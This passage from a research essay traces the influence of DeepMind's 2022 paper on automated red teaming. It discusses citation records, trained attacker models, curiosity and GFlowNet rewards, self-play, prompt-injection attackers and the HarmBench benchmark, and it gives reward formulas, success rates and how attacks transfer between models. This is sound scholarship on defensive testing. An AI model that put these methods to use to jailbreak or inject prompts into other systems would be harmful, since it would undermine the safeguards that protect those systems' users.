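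People have to check AdaTest's tests because each one consists of an input and an expectation about the output. If GPT-3 writes a sentence that a sentiment classifier is supposed to call neutral, someone has to check that the sentence really is neutral. DeepMind's method could do without this check because an offensive reply from a chatbot is a failure almost regardless of the question. A poor question therefore wastes only computing time. Ziegler and colleagues still needed people, because only a reader could tell whether a character had been hurt.

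Yu and Sagae's earlier work weakens this argument, because they had already judged replies with a classifier and left people out of the attack. They lacked the prompted attacker and the scale, but someone who had read their paper and used GPT-3 could have combined the two without any further discovery. It therefore seems that another team would soon have built the basic loop. The comparison of four generators, with its evidence that more successful attacks are less varied, depended more on this team and its resources.

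### How much the dates can decide

The dates show that neither AdaTest's use of GPT-3 nor Yu and Sagae's idea of training an attacker on a classifier's score came from the DeepMind paper, so a later attacker with only these features is weak evidence of the paper's influence. But dates cannot show which earlier papers a later team had read, and many researchers may have first met Yu and Sagae's idea in the DeepMind version.

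They also give only a rough idea of how long the method would have taken to appear without the paper. The near misses all fall in the last few of the 20 months between GPT-3 and the paper, or just after, so the chance of a similar paper was probably rising. In that case, the further wait would have been shorter than the roughly 20 months expected if the chance had stayed constant.

Later work is little help in estimating how much longer the method would have taken to appear without the DeepMind paper. Perez was also the lead author of Anthropic's model-written evaluations of December 2022, and the people who developed automated jailbreak searches in 2023 could all have read the DeepMind paper. The best evidence comes from the few projects already under way in February 2022. They make a delay of several months to a year plausible for the basic loop of attacker, target and judge. The delay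 for the trained attacker is harder to estimate, because Yu and Sagae had shown that a small version worked, but few groups had the hardware to train one with 280 billion parameters.

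## What the citation record shows

A citation shows that a later author at least knew of the 2022 paper, and by this measure the paper is among the best known of its conference year. Citations are a weaker guide to how many researchers use the method.

### Citation counts and rank

Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (March 2026) ranks the paper third among the most influential papers of EMNLP 2022. EMNLP's programme chairs (2022) accepted 829 of 4,190 submissions for the main conference, so third place puts the paper in the top 0.4% of those accepted. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, which studies why examples in a prompt help a language model, ranked first. Third place is a strong result because few people worked on automated red teaming in 2022, whereas the question in the top-ranked paper matters to almost everyone who prompts these models.

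The ranking measures influence by citations. According to Paper Digest's *Most Influential EMNLP Papers (2026-03 Version)* (2026), a program builds the list from citations in research papers and granted patents and picks 15 papers for each year. The certificate doesn't include citation counts, so third place could be close to first or far behind it. The ranking compares papers of the same age, which removes the advantage older papers have in raw citation counts.

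Citation counts for the paper by Perez and colleagues vary widely. The Large Language Model Bible, an online catalogue, lists 91 citations with no date, and this count is probably old. NLPExplorer, a search site for language-processing papers, wrongly shows "No Citations Yet" for the conference version.

Citation averages for other AI safety papers make it hard to see how a paper with 91 citations could rank third at a major conference. ETO's *AI safety*, a page of statistics from the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, covers articles published from 2019 to 2024. Those with an American author average 48.1 citations, and those with a British author average 37.8. A second table covers only 1,643 of the 11,829 American articles. These average 235.3 citations and account for about two-thirds of all citations to American articles. A paper with 91 citations would be above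 the overall averages but far below the average for this smaller group.

The counts may disagree partly because the preprint and conference versions of the paper by Perez and colleagues have separate records and identifiers, and authors cite either one. Khandelwal (2026), in *AdversaBench*, still cites the preprint, more than three years after the conference. An index that doesn't merge the two records splits the count between them, and an index that covers only conference papers misses every citation in a preprint.

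### Papers that are easy to confuse with it

Counting by name is also unreliable, because "Perez et al. 2022" can refer to another paper with the same lead author. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023) used language models to write 154 sets of test questions about how models behave. Anthropic released the paper in December 2022 and it appeared at a conference in July 2023, so authors cite it under either year. The ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing papers, lists both this paper and the DeepMind one on Ethan Perez's author page.

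DeepMind's "Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" is easy to confuse with the later "Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations" because both are cited as "Perez et al. 2022" and both use a language model to write tests. The later paper is mostly about tendencies. For example, it reports that larger models more often repeat a user's own opinion back to the user, and that training on human feedback can make a model express stronger political views. A passage about provoking harmful replies or training an attacker therefore most likely refers to the DeepMind paper. A passage that credits "Perez et al. 2022" with model-written tests in general could mean either one, and a reader has to check the reference list.

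Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro, who had no part in either paper, wrote a 2022 paper on prompt injection, an attack in which someone puts instructions into the text a model is processing so that the model follows them instead of its developer's. Most authors cite the paper as "Perez and Ribeiro", but a search for "Perez 2022" will also find it. Ian Ribeiro is not the Ribeiro who worked on AdaTest.

The DeepMind paper is also easy to confuse with Anthropic's August 2022 study of human red teaming, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. The two titles begin with the same four words, and the papers share an author. An automated citation count should therefore match the full title or the identifier.

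### Growth of the field

Even a correct citation count would need to be adjusted for the growth of the field. Suppose one in ten papers published on automated red teaming each year cites the 2022 paper. If the number of papers published on the topic each year triples, the 2022 paper's yearly citations also triple, even though the share of papers citing it has not changed.

Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), three researchers at the Indian technology company Infosys, report growth of about this size. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, they count 376 publications in 2022, 569 in 2023, 2,043 in 2024 and 1,352 in 2025, which they describe as a roughly threefold increase. The 2025 count is 3.6 times the 2022 count, but a third lower than the 2024 count.

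These yearly figures are a poor measure of the field. They add up to 4,340, exactly the number of records the team kept after taking at most the top 1,000 results from each of five databases. Google Scholar alone had returned 1.25 million results. The figures therefore depend heavily on which records each database ranked highest.

The search was also very broad. In Scopus, one of the five databases, it accepted any open-access computer science paper in English whose abstract contained at least one of 19 terms, one of which was just "automated". CIFAR, MNIST and ImageNet, three datasets for training and testing image classifiers, appeared in the results much more often than any red-teaming benchmark, so many of the papers evidently had nothing to do with attacks on language models. The team left out arXiv, the preprint site that they say hosts most of the relevant work.

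Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, searched more narrowly. They started from earlier reviews, searched four archives for "red-teaming" and "automated red-teaming", and followed up related papers until they stopped finding new ones. By November 2026 they had 228 works, 38 on red teaming by people and 190 on automated approaches. They excluded fixed jailbreak prompts and attacks that use a model's internals without prompting or fine-tuning an attacker, so the total number of automated methods must be higher than 190.

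Their total isn't broken down by year, so it doesn't give a growth rate. It still supports the claim that automated red teaming has become a sizeable specialty better than the Infosys figures do, because only a handful of teams did comparable work before mid-2022. AI safety research also grew overall. ETO counted 66% more articles by authors in the United States in 2024 than in 2019, and 365% more by authors in China. This growth alone would have brought the paper some of its citations.

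### How later papers use the citation

The wording of individual citations is more informative than the totals. The table covers three works that cite the 2022 paper and one that describes the same set-up without citing it. It includes two of these works because they review the field, AdversaBench because it is a recent tool for automated red teaming, and the 2023 study because it extends AdaTest, so they are not a random sample. The possible levels of uptake are mention, comparison, extension and operational use.

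| Work | What it credits to the 2022 paper | What it builds on | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, 2023 | Cited in addition to the AdaTest paper | AdaTest | Mention |
| Khandelwal, June 2026 | Showing that one model can write attacks on another at scale | Structured changes to hand-written prompts | Mention |
| Feffer and colleagues, November 2026, overview of methods | Fine-tuning the attacker | PAIR, a later method that rewrites prompts | Mention |
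| Feffer and colleagues, November 2026, analysis of instructions | Giving a fine-tuned attacker a one-sentence instruction | Instructions from five human red-teaming exercises | Mention |
| Srivastava and colleagues, February 2026 | Nothing | – | No citation |

AdversaBench cites the 2022 work only as the origin of the idea. Khandelwal credits Perez and colleagues in one sentence, then writes that later systems tend to make structured changes to existing prompts because this makes it easier to tell why a prompt worked.

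AdversaBench does the same. It starts from 45 hand-written prompts, each with a description of the correct behaviour. An attacker model applies one of five kinds of change, such as adding a misleading condition or a conflicting requirement. Three judge models vote on the target's reply, and a fourth decides when they disagree. The program makes up to five attempts per prompt. Each time, it has an 80% chance of reusing the kind of change that has worked best so far on similar tasks, and otherwise it picks one at random.

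AdversaBench uses the same loop of attacker, target and judge as the 2022 paper, but its hand-written prompts bring back some of the labour that Perez and colleagues wanted to remove. It also favours types of change that have already worked, which resembles DeepMind's stochastic few-shot generation, although that method reuses whole questions. Many search programs favour past successes, so this resemblance is too general to make AdversaBench an extension of the 2022 paper.

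Feffer and colleagues cite "Perez et al., 2022" for a fine-tuned attacker in both passages, which suggests they mean the DeepMind paper rather than the paper on model-written evaluations. Their overview puts methods that only prompt the attacker in a separate group and gives later papers as the examples, although two of the four DeepMind generators also used prompting alone. A reader who knew the 2022 paper only from this overview would think it was about training.

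The team's experiment hints at why recent authors credit the paper and then turn to other methods. The team had an attacker model write lists of prompts from an instruction, much as in zero-shot generation, and these failed when sent directly to the targets. The team then refined them with PAIR, in which an attacker model repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to the target's replies. Even the refined prompts succeeded less than a fifth of the time on average.

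The comparison with 2022 is not exact, because success in this experiment required usable harmful content, while DeepMind's judge only detected offensive language. Still, the targets included small open models with few safeguards. If a plain request for attack prompts fails even against those, a researcher who wants high success rates in 2026 has good reason to choose a newer method.

All the citations in the table are mentions, but the table covers too few works to show what is typical. Among citations that gave background, used earlier work, compared with it or extended it, the 2016 study of citation purposes found that about 58% gave background. At that rate, three works chosen at random would all make only mentions about one time in five. Some acknowledgements are stronger. Researchers who trained an attacker to be curious call the 2022 paper "seminal", and OpenAI researchers acknowledge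 a debt to it. Testing tools such as garak and PyRIT also list references in their documentation, which an index of research papers would normally miss.

### Citations without influence, and influence without citations

The most direct way to learn whether a citation reflects influence is to ask the author who made it. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How Status of Research Papers Affects the Way They Are Read and Cited*, surveyed 9,380 authors in 15 fields about 17,154 randomly chosen citations. Respondents said 54% of the cited works had little or no influence on them. Citations of the most cited papers were two to three times as likely as others to reflect substantial influence. One reason seems to be that researchers who see that a paper has few citations think less of it and then read it more superficially.

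The survey does not support dismissing citations of a famous paper as habit. If its pattern holds for red teaming, the 2022 paper's high rank is mild evidence that its citations reflect more influence than average. But the survey's measure of influence does not distinguish between influencing someone's choice of topic and supplying the method.

Ritual citation can still inflate the paper's apparent influence. Once a paper becomes the standard reference for a topic, researchers cite it in their introductions because reviewers expect it, or copy the citation from another paper's reference list. The 2022 paper is likely to attract such citations because its title describes the whole topic. If its citations followed the proportions in the 2016 sample, about 13 in every 1,000 would come from papers that extended it. The true share could well be higher, because that sample covers citations of all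 kinds of work, and a paper that introduces a method gives others more to extend. A raw count also includes citations from close colleagues, such as the one in DeepMind's report on Gopher.

Citation counts can also understate influence. When an idea becomes common knowledge, people stop citing its source. Few biologists, for example, now cite Watson and Crick when they mention the double helix. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". It affects successful ideas most, so a method that everyone uses may receive fewer citations than one that specialists still argue about.

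The Infosys review may be an example of uptake without citation. Srivastava and colleagues write that automated red teaming typically combines an attack model, a target model and a judge model. This is the 2022 paper's set-up, but that paper is not among the review's 65 references. The review excluded arXiv from its literature search, but that doesn't explain the omission, because its reference list contains many preprints and the 2022 paper had also appeared at a major conference.

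The authors may have regarded the set-up as common knowledge, or learned it from a later paper without knowing its origin. In both cases the 2022 paper could have influenced them indirectly. They may also have found the set-up in a source that did not draw on DeepMind's work. The review contains none of the 2022 paper's more specific choices, such as its formula for weighting earlier successes, so the missing citation is not evidence of hidden influence.

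## Experiments that extended the trained attacker

Several research teams kept the 2022 paper's training loop, in which an attacker model earns reward when a judge flags the target's reply, but changed what else the attacker is rewarded for. They were all concerned about mode collapse, in which the attacker keeps producing similar questions. DeepMind's most successful attacker had put the word "invisible" in 78% of its questions, and later teams saw much the same repetition when they trained their own attackers.

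### Why a trained attacker repeats itself

If one question always draws an offensive reply, only the KL penalty discourages an attacker from asking nothing else. Let $\beta$ be the weight of the penalty, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model that the attacker started from, and $R(x)$ the expected reward for a question $x$. If training worked perfectly, the attacker would end up writing each question with probability

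$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}.$$

When $\beta$ is small, a tiny advantage in reward outweighs almost everything else. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) sets $\beta$ to 0.001. At that value, an extra 0.01 of reward multiplies a question's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

Real training adds a further problem, because the attacker learns only from the questions it currently writes. Once one pattern dominates its output, it rarely produces others, so training rarely reinforces those that would work as well. A larger $\beta$ slows the collapse, but it also keeps the attacker close to a starting model that may be poor at provoking failures.

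### Rewards for new questions

Hong and colleagues, based at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, borrowed their remedy from research on curiosity in reinforcement learning, where a program earns extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Their attacker maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big].$$

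Here $z$ is the text that the attacker continues, $x$ is the test case it writes and $y$ is the target's reply. The first two terms are the 2022 objective in slightly different form, and the other two are new. $R(y)$ is the judge's probability that the reply is toxic, whereas DeepMind's reward rose more and more steeply as that probability neared 1.

The entropy bonus, $-\lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z)$, rewards the attacker more for test cases that it was unlikely to write. In theory, the bonus should have a large effect. With the team's weight of $\lambda_E = 0.01$, and leaving the novelty rewards aside, it changes the divisor in the exponent above from 0.001 to 0.011. An extra 0.01 of reward then multiplies a question's odds by about 2.5. The bonus also weakens the pull toward ordinary language.

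In the experiments, however, the entropy bonus alone only slightly increased the variety of meaning and did not increase the variety of wording, probably because training gets stuck long before it reaches the ideal distribution. For example, an attacker can choose at random among ten questions it already produces without ever writing a new one.

The novelty rewards $B_i$ address this by comparing each new test case with everything the attacker has written so far in training. One penalises Self-BLEU overlap with the earlier test cases. The other penalises similarity in meaning, which it measures by converting each test case into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. A successful test case therefore earns less each time the attacker repeats it.

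Perez and colleagues had used Self-BLEU to measure how repetitive their generators were, and Hong and colleagues turned this measure into a reward. They also scored the attackers on variety of wording and meaning, which favours their method because only their own attacker had been trained for either. The ablation is somewhat reassuring, since adding only the reward for new wording also increased the variety of meaning.

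The attacker was a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, about 2,000 times smaller than Gopher. In one task, it received the first four words of a film review and added a few more, which the target then continued. In the other, it received a numbered list of three ordinary instructions and added a fourth. The targets for this second task were another small GPT-2 and Dolly, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each method produced 100,000 test cases in the first task and 40,000 in the second, and the team repeated every run with three random seeds.

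For three of the four baselines, the team rebuilt DeepMind's zero-shot, few-shot and reinforcement learning generators. On film reviews, the curious attacker drew toxic replies about as often as the plain trained attacker, with much more variety. On instructions, it drew them more often and with more variety. The team also tried the 2022 paper's remedy, a stronger KL penalty, which increased variety but reduced success. No setting matched the curious attacker on both. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the attacker's choice of words more random, helped less than the novelty rewards.

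These results show that a small attacker can benefit from reinforcement learning, which the 2022 paper had not tested. They are a less reliable measure of DeepMind's own generators, because the copies differ from the originals. The few-shot prompt contained two examples instead of DeepMind's five. The trained attacker started from GPT-2 without the supervised stage, and it learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. The team did not rebuild the supervised generator.

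Of nine hand-picked questions that the plain trained attacker wrote for Dolly, eight ask for the difference between two kinds of people. The nine from the curious attacker differ much more in wording, but five of them are about sex.

The paper's most striking result came from Llama 2, a Meta chat model with extensive safety training. Meta's own tests with a standard set of prompts had found no toxic replies, but the curious attacker found 196 prompts whose replies the judge classified as toxic. Some of the printed examples make that number doubtful. The judge assigned a 94% probability of toxicity to a polite reply telling the user that becoming a doctor is unrealistic because the user is a language model. It assigned 51% to a reply denying that college football is a real activity. Few people would call these foolish replies toxic, so the 196 are only candidates, as DeepMind's 18,444 were.

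Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people, themselves and coworkers, to attack Llama 2 by hand for five minutes each. None of the 100 attempts crossed the judge's threshold. The researchers take this as evidence for the strength of automated testing, but the comparison is too small to support that. If the trained attacker wrote 40,000 test cases, as in the other instruction experiments, about one in 200 succeeded. People with the same success rate would have about a 61% chance of failing all 100 attempts.

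Hong and colleagues call the 2022 paper the closest earlier work and "a seminal work in RL for automated red-teaming LLMs". They don't cite Yu and Sagae's earlier trained attacker, so they apparently learned the idea from DeepMind.

### A judge built during the test

The fourth baseline came from *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), in which Casper, Lin and colleagues raised a more basic objection to the 2022 set-up. They argued that a developer who already has a classifier that recognises a failure could use it to filter the training data or the replies, so testing would add little. Hong and colleagues answer that a filter may have to reject many replies before one passes, which takes a lot of computation, and that sometimes none will pass. The DeepMind results suggest another answer. The failures led the team to a joke in Gopher's training text and to weaknesses in the chatbot's prompt,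 and a filter would have hidden both.

Casper and colleagues start without a judge and build one from the target's output. In the "explore" step, they sample a large amount of text from the target, group it by the target's internal activity and draw equally from each group, so that rare kinds of output are represented. In the "establish" step, people label this sample, and the researchers train five classifiers on the labels. The "exploit" step resembles the 2022 method. The researchers use reinforcement learning to train an attacker, here a larger GPT-2, to write prompts whose continuations the new classifiers flag.

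They added a reward for variety because, they write, mode collapse had been a problem for Perez and colleagues and for an earlier method called RLPrompt. The reward measures how far apart the prompts in a training batch are, according to the target's embeddings. In a trial on GPT-2-xl, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the share of toxic text rose from under 1% to 31%. When the team removed the variety reward, the attacker produced little except the words "would" and "you", and none of the continuations were toxic. Mode collapse can therefore make an attack fail entirely, although DeepMind's attacker still succeeded when its prompts were repetitive.

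The main experiment looked for false statements from GPT-3. People labelled 20,000 of its statements as commonly known to be true, commonly known to be false, or neither. Classifiers trained on these labels rated 30% of the original sample as false, and 74% of what GPT-3 wrote in response to the attacker. For comparison, the team trained a second attacker against classifiers trained on CREAK, an existing dataset of true and false claims. Those classifiers rated 95% of the responses to the second attacker as false, but it had learned to elicit text that they misjudged, which was mostly toxic or violent and made no claim that could be true or false.

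The failure with CREAK is good evidence that a judge trained on unrelated text can mislead an attacker, a danger that the 2022 paper only discussed. The evidence that the custom judge works is weaker. It recognised only 44% of the false statements in held-out examples, and the 74% figure was measured using the judge itself. The printed continuations are garbled fragments about American politics, many of them too incoherent to be true or false.

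Hong and colleagues found that this attacker succeeded about as often as theirs on instructions but repeated itself more. They attribute the repetition to the attacker seeking variety in the target's replies, but Casper and colleagues describe a reward for variety in the prompts. The baseline may therefore differ slightly from the published method. A simpler explanation, if the baseline does match the published method, is that the reward compares prompts only within a batch, so the attacker can write the same varied set again in the next batch.

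Casper and colleagues cite the 2022 paper as a precedent for training an attacker with reinforcement learning, and they thank Ethan Perez for advice on the project. They attribute the trained attacker to "Perez et al., 2022a" in some places and "2022b" in others, so automated citation counts could easily be wrong.

### Attackers that sample in proportion to reward

Even with more terms added to the reward, the attacker is still trained to maximise it. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) wanted an attacker that writes each prompt with probability proportional to its reward. Given a choice between two prompts with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, an attacker that maximises reward should always choose the first, while a proportional attacker chooses it 53% of the time.

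They used a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a type of model that other researchers had introduced in 2021 for generating objects such as graphs and sequences. Let $s(x, y)$ be the judge's probability that the reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is toxic. The reward is

$$R(x) = \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_y[\log s(x,y)]\Big)\cdot p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}.$$

The first factor is larger for prompts that draw more toxic replies, and the second is larger for prompts that the original language model rates as more probable. The smaller the constant $\beta$, the more the weight shifts toward prompts with the highest-scoring replies. With $\beta = 1$, a prompt whose replies always score 0.9 gets 1.8 times the weight of an equally probable one whose replies always score 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gets about 357 times the weight.

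For each prompt, training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \left(\log \frac{Z\, p(x)}{R(x)}\right)^2,$$

where $p(x)$ is the attacker's probability of writing the prompt and $Z$ is a constant that it learns along the way. The loss is zero for every prompt when $p(x) = R(x)/Z$, which is exactly proportional sampling.

The new objective is close to the 2022 one. If $\gamma = 1$, its target distribution is the one that KL-penalised reinforcement learning would ideally reach with $\log s$ as the reward. Lee and colleagues note that for sequences, GFlowNets are equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning that rewards randomness. The practical difference is in training, where the new loss applies to any prompt, so the attacker can keep learning from stored successes after it has stopped writing them.

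Even so, the GFlowNet alone did poorly against targets with safety training, where success is rare. The team therefore added a second stage, in which they fine-tuned the original language model on the prompts that had scored well during training, weighting each equally. This stage took about two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the first. DeepMind had also fine-tuned its attacker on successful test cases, but it did so before reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues credit the idea for their second stage to work on imitating experts.

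The table shows the percentage of prompts that drew toxic replies from Gemma-2b, the small Google model that the attackers trained against. The other columns show the results when the team sent the same prompts to models that the attackers had not trained against. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, used here to maximise reward under a KL penalty. Lee and colleagues trace this objective to both the 2022 paper and Hong and colleagues.

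| Attacker | Gemma-2b | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | 18.3 | 8.1 | 20.3 | 25.5 |
| Supervised learning | 3.9 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| REINFORCE | 98.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.8 |
| Curiosity rewards | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GFlowNet | 11.6 | 5.2 | 13.2 | 43.6 |
| GFlowNet and fine-tuning | 85.2 | 27.4 | 52.0 | 66.6 |

REINFORCE had the highest success rate against Gemma-2b, but it found essentially one prompt, which makes it nearly useless as a test. That prompt also worked on Mistral but on none of the other nine models the team tried. The two-stage attacker had a somewhat lower success rate against its own target but found prompts that worked on all of them. In a separate test, 65% of the prompts from an attacker trained against Llama 2 also succeeded against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model much larger than any of the training targets.

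The zeros for the curiosity rewards are hard to reconcile with the 196 prompts that Hong and colleagues found for Llama 2. In another of Lee and colleagues' tests, the attacker trained with curiosity rewards also failed against Llama 2, although its prompts were more varied than those of the GFlowNet. One possible explanation is that Lee and colleagues used a stricter classifier, Llama Guard, for these models. An attacker that never gets a reward for success has only the novelty rewards to follow, so it learns to write varied, harmless questions. Hong and colleagues had warned that the novelty weights need tuning for this reason, and a competing team may not have tuned them as carefully as the inventors would have. The result therefore shows only that curiosity rewards can fail against a well-protected target.

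Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma-2b, in a single round, to refuse 1,024 prompts from each attacker, and then attacked the resulting models. The model trained on the two-stage attacker's prompts resisted the other reinforcement learning attackers best, while none of the models trained on other prompts could resist the two-stage attacker. A collapsed attacker is therefore of little use for training as well as for testing, because a target learns little from refusing the same prompt repeatedly.

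*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) uses a contrastive version of the loss to make training these attackers more stable. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) fine-tunes a model into an "attack specialist" and then trains it in a loop with a victim and an evaluator. Like DeepMind's method, it uses supervised learning first and then trains with a reward.

### Attackers and targets that learn together

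All these attackers were trained against a target that did not change. Perez and colleagues had proposed training the attacker and target together but had not tried it, and by 2025 other teams had done so.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a given request to make it more deceptive, and the defender replies. Half the requests are harmless, and the attacker also scores when the defender refuses one of these, so the defender can't win by refusing everything. In both roles, the model reasons in private before it answers.

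The paper includes a proof that the defender is safe at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy alone. The proof assumes that unsafe replies score below zero and a plain refusal scores exactly zero, so the defender can guarantee at least zero by always refusing. If any prompt still drew a negative score, the attacker would gain by switching to it, and the two would not be at equilibrium. The guarantee depends on how accurately the judge scores replies, and the authors acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

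For comparison, they trained an attacker against a fixed defender, a setup they call similar to the 2022 approach. This attacker suffered mode collapse, with 86.3% of its attacks using a single tactic from a list of 35. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. But self-play without the private reasoning produced the least varied attacks of all, so training against a changing defender does not prevent mode collapse on its own.

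The defenders improved. On one set of disguised harmful requests, a 14-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model Qwen gave harmful replies 74% of the time before training and 37% after self-play, compared with 51% after training on a fixed set of attacks. This supports the 2022 prediction that joint training would make targets more robust, though 37% is still far from the safety that the proof describes.

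OpenAI has since applied self-play on a much larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) used about as much computing power to train an attacker as the company uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and his co-author Nikhil Kandpal had also worked on the 2019 search for universal triggers. GPT-Red mainly looks for prompt injections, which it hides in something the target reads, such as a web page or an email. It can test an attack on the target and revise it based on the result before submitting it. It gets no reward for an attack that breaks the rules, for example by editing a file that a real attacker couldn't reach.

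Mode collapse appeared here too. When the team trained only the attacker, it did well mainly against the defender it had trained on and was more likely to repeat itself. Self-play with a single defender often had the same result. The team then trained against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single attack worked on all of them. In one test with nine defenders, an attack found for one defender often failed on the others, which the team takes as a sign of variety. Lee and colleagues read such failures as a sign of collapse. Both readings can be right, because an attack may fail elsewhere either because the attacker produces only one kind of attack or because it fits its attacks to each target. Transfer between models is therefore a poor measure of variety unless the attacks are also compared.

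OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red then succeeded less than 4% of the time against that model in a simulated version of a public prompt injection contest. OpenAI was applying to its main product line the repeated cycle of finding and fixing failures that Perez and colleagues had imagined.

Larger scale and newer algorithms have not removed the original problem of attackers losing variety. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and Minnich (2026) trained attackers at Microsoft with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each output against others in the same group. They first trained the attacker alone, then alternated between updating the attacker and the defender. The attacks were effective and worked on other models, but their variety still tended to collapse during training.

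None of these three papers cites the 2022 proposal as the source of its joint training. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their work as building on recent self-play research. Wallace and colleagues cite the DeepMind paper as an early example of automated red teaming on narrow goals, and name three papers from 2023 and 2025 as the most similar to theirs.

The Self-RedTeam paper cites Perez and colleagues for self-play, but the citation appears to be a mistake. It describes their work as self-play with recurrent neural networks, an older type of language model. The DeepMind team used Gopher, which is a transformer, and did no self-play. Elsewhere the paper cites a study of social deduction games for recurrent networks, so the authors probably confused the two studies. Someone relying on a citation index could mistake this citation for evidence that the 2022 paper inspired joint training.

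The idea of joint training also had older sources. Perez and colleagues compared it to generative adversarial networks, which date from 2014. Wallace and colleagues trace adversarial training to work on image classifiers from the same period, and Liu and colleagues start from the game theory of the 1940s and 1950s. A team that knew any of this work could have thought of the idea without getting it from the DeepMind paper.

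### What a shared objective can prove

A shared training objective is weak evidence that a later method descends from DeepMind's, even for attackers that train alone. The DeepMind paper, Hong and colleagues' paper and Self-RedTeam all use a reward minus a KL penalty. DeepMind took the penalty from four papers published between 2017 and 2019, two of them led by Natasha Jaques. Liu and colleagues credit the same two papers for the penalty in Self-RedTeam, and Jaques is one of its senior authors. Self-RedTeam therefore took this term from Jaques's work rather than from DeepMind.

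Hong and colleagues credit the penalty to a 2020 paper on summarising text and call it common practice. Like Casper and colleagues, they trained their attackers with trlx, a public software library for reinforcement learning on language models. By 2023, researchers could get most of the 2022 method for training an attacker from a general-purpose tool.

More specific similarities can also mislead. Lee and colleagues' reward has much the same exponential form as the weighting in DeepMind's few-shot generator, but this resemblance alone would not justify calling their method a descendant. The exponential form is the usual way to sharpen or flatten a probability distribution, and their reward follows from the statistical theory behind GFlowNets.

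Three papers extended the 2022 method, judging by their text and their experiments. Lee and colleagues credit the 2022 paper with turning red teaming into a reinforcement learning problem, and they set out to fix the collapse that results. Hong and colleagues rebuilt three of the DeepMind paper's four generators, and their attacker continues a numbered list, much as DeepMind's did. Casper and colleagues adopted the trained attacker, responded to its known fault and took advice from the DeepMind paper's lead author. Self-RedTeam trained an attacker in the 2022 style only as a comparison, to show that self-play does better. GPT-Red only mentions the DeepMind paper. The DeepMind paper may have influenced it indirectly, because one of the three papers that GPT-Red identifies as most similar appears to be Self-RedTeam. That influence would be on a baseline, not on the idea of joint training.

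## Benchmarks that compared the 2022 generators with other attacks

The zero-shot and stochastic few-shot generators need no training, so other teams can easily rebuild them. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, February 2024) compared them with much newer attacks. It tested 18 attack methods on 33 target models, using the same list of harmful requests and the same rules for judging the replies.

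### How HarmBench scores an attack

Before HarmBench, results from different papers were hard to compare. Mazeika and colleagues list ten papers on automated attacks and count at least nine evaluation methods among them. Perez and colleagues had tested their four generators, but none of the other nine papers tested any of them. The maximum reply length allowed for the target model could also change the attack success rate by up to 30%, so HarmBench fixes it at 512 tokens.

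HarmBench starts from 510 "behaviours", each describing one specific thing that a public chatbot should not do. The team wrote them after summarising the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. Of the behaviours, 400 are text only and 110 include an image. For each behaviour, the attack writes test cases meant to elicit it, and the judge decides whether the target's reply carries it out or clearly tries to. Malicious code with a bug still counts, because the benchmark measures a model's willingness rather than its skill.

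The judge is a version of Meta's Llama 2 that the team trained on verdicts from GPT-4. It agreed with human labels 93% of the time, compared with 88% for an earlier judge built on GPT-4 and 70% for a search for stock refusal phrases, which several papers had relied on. For the 100 behaviours that involve copyrighted text, a program checks whether the text appears in the reply. Researchers may tune their attacks on 100 of the behaviours, and the other 410 are for testing only.

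### What the team changed in the 2022 generators

HarmBench includes only two of the four generators. It omits the supervised and reinforcement learning versions because the team lacked the resources to train a new attacker model for every behaviour. The two omitted generators were DeepMind's most successful, so HarmBench does not show how a trained attacker would have ranked.

Mazeika and colleagues rebuilt the other two from the descriptions in the 2022 paper. They adjusted the zero-shot prompt to suit their task and changed the few-shot generator more heavily. DeepMind's few-shot generator drew its examples from a finished pool of zero-shot questions, favouring those whose replies the judge had scored as offensive. The HarmBench version repeats the process over several rounds and favours examples that make the target more likely to produce a chosen string of text, such as the opening words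 of a compliant answer.

The second change means that a tester needs the target's token probabilities to calculate that likelihood, whereas the 2022 method used only the text of the reply. This is probably why HarmBench has no few-shot scores for GPT-4, Claude or Gemini, which are available only through their developers' services.

### The scores

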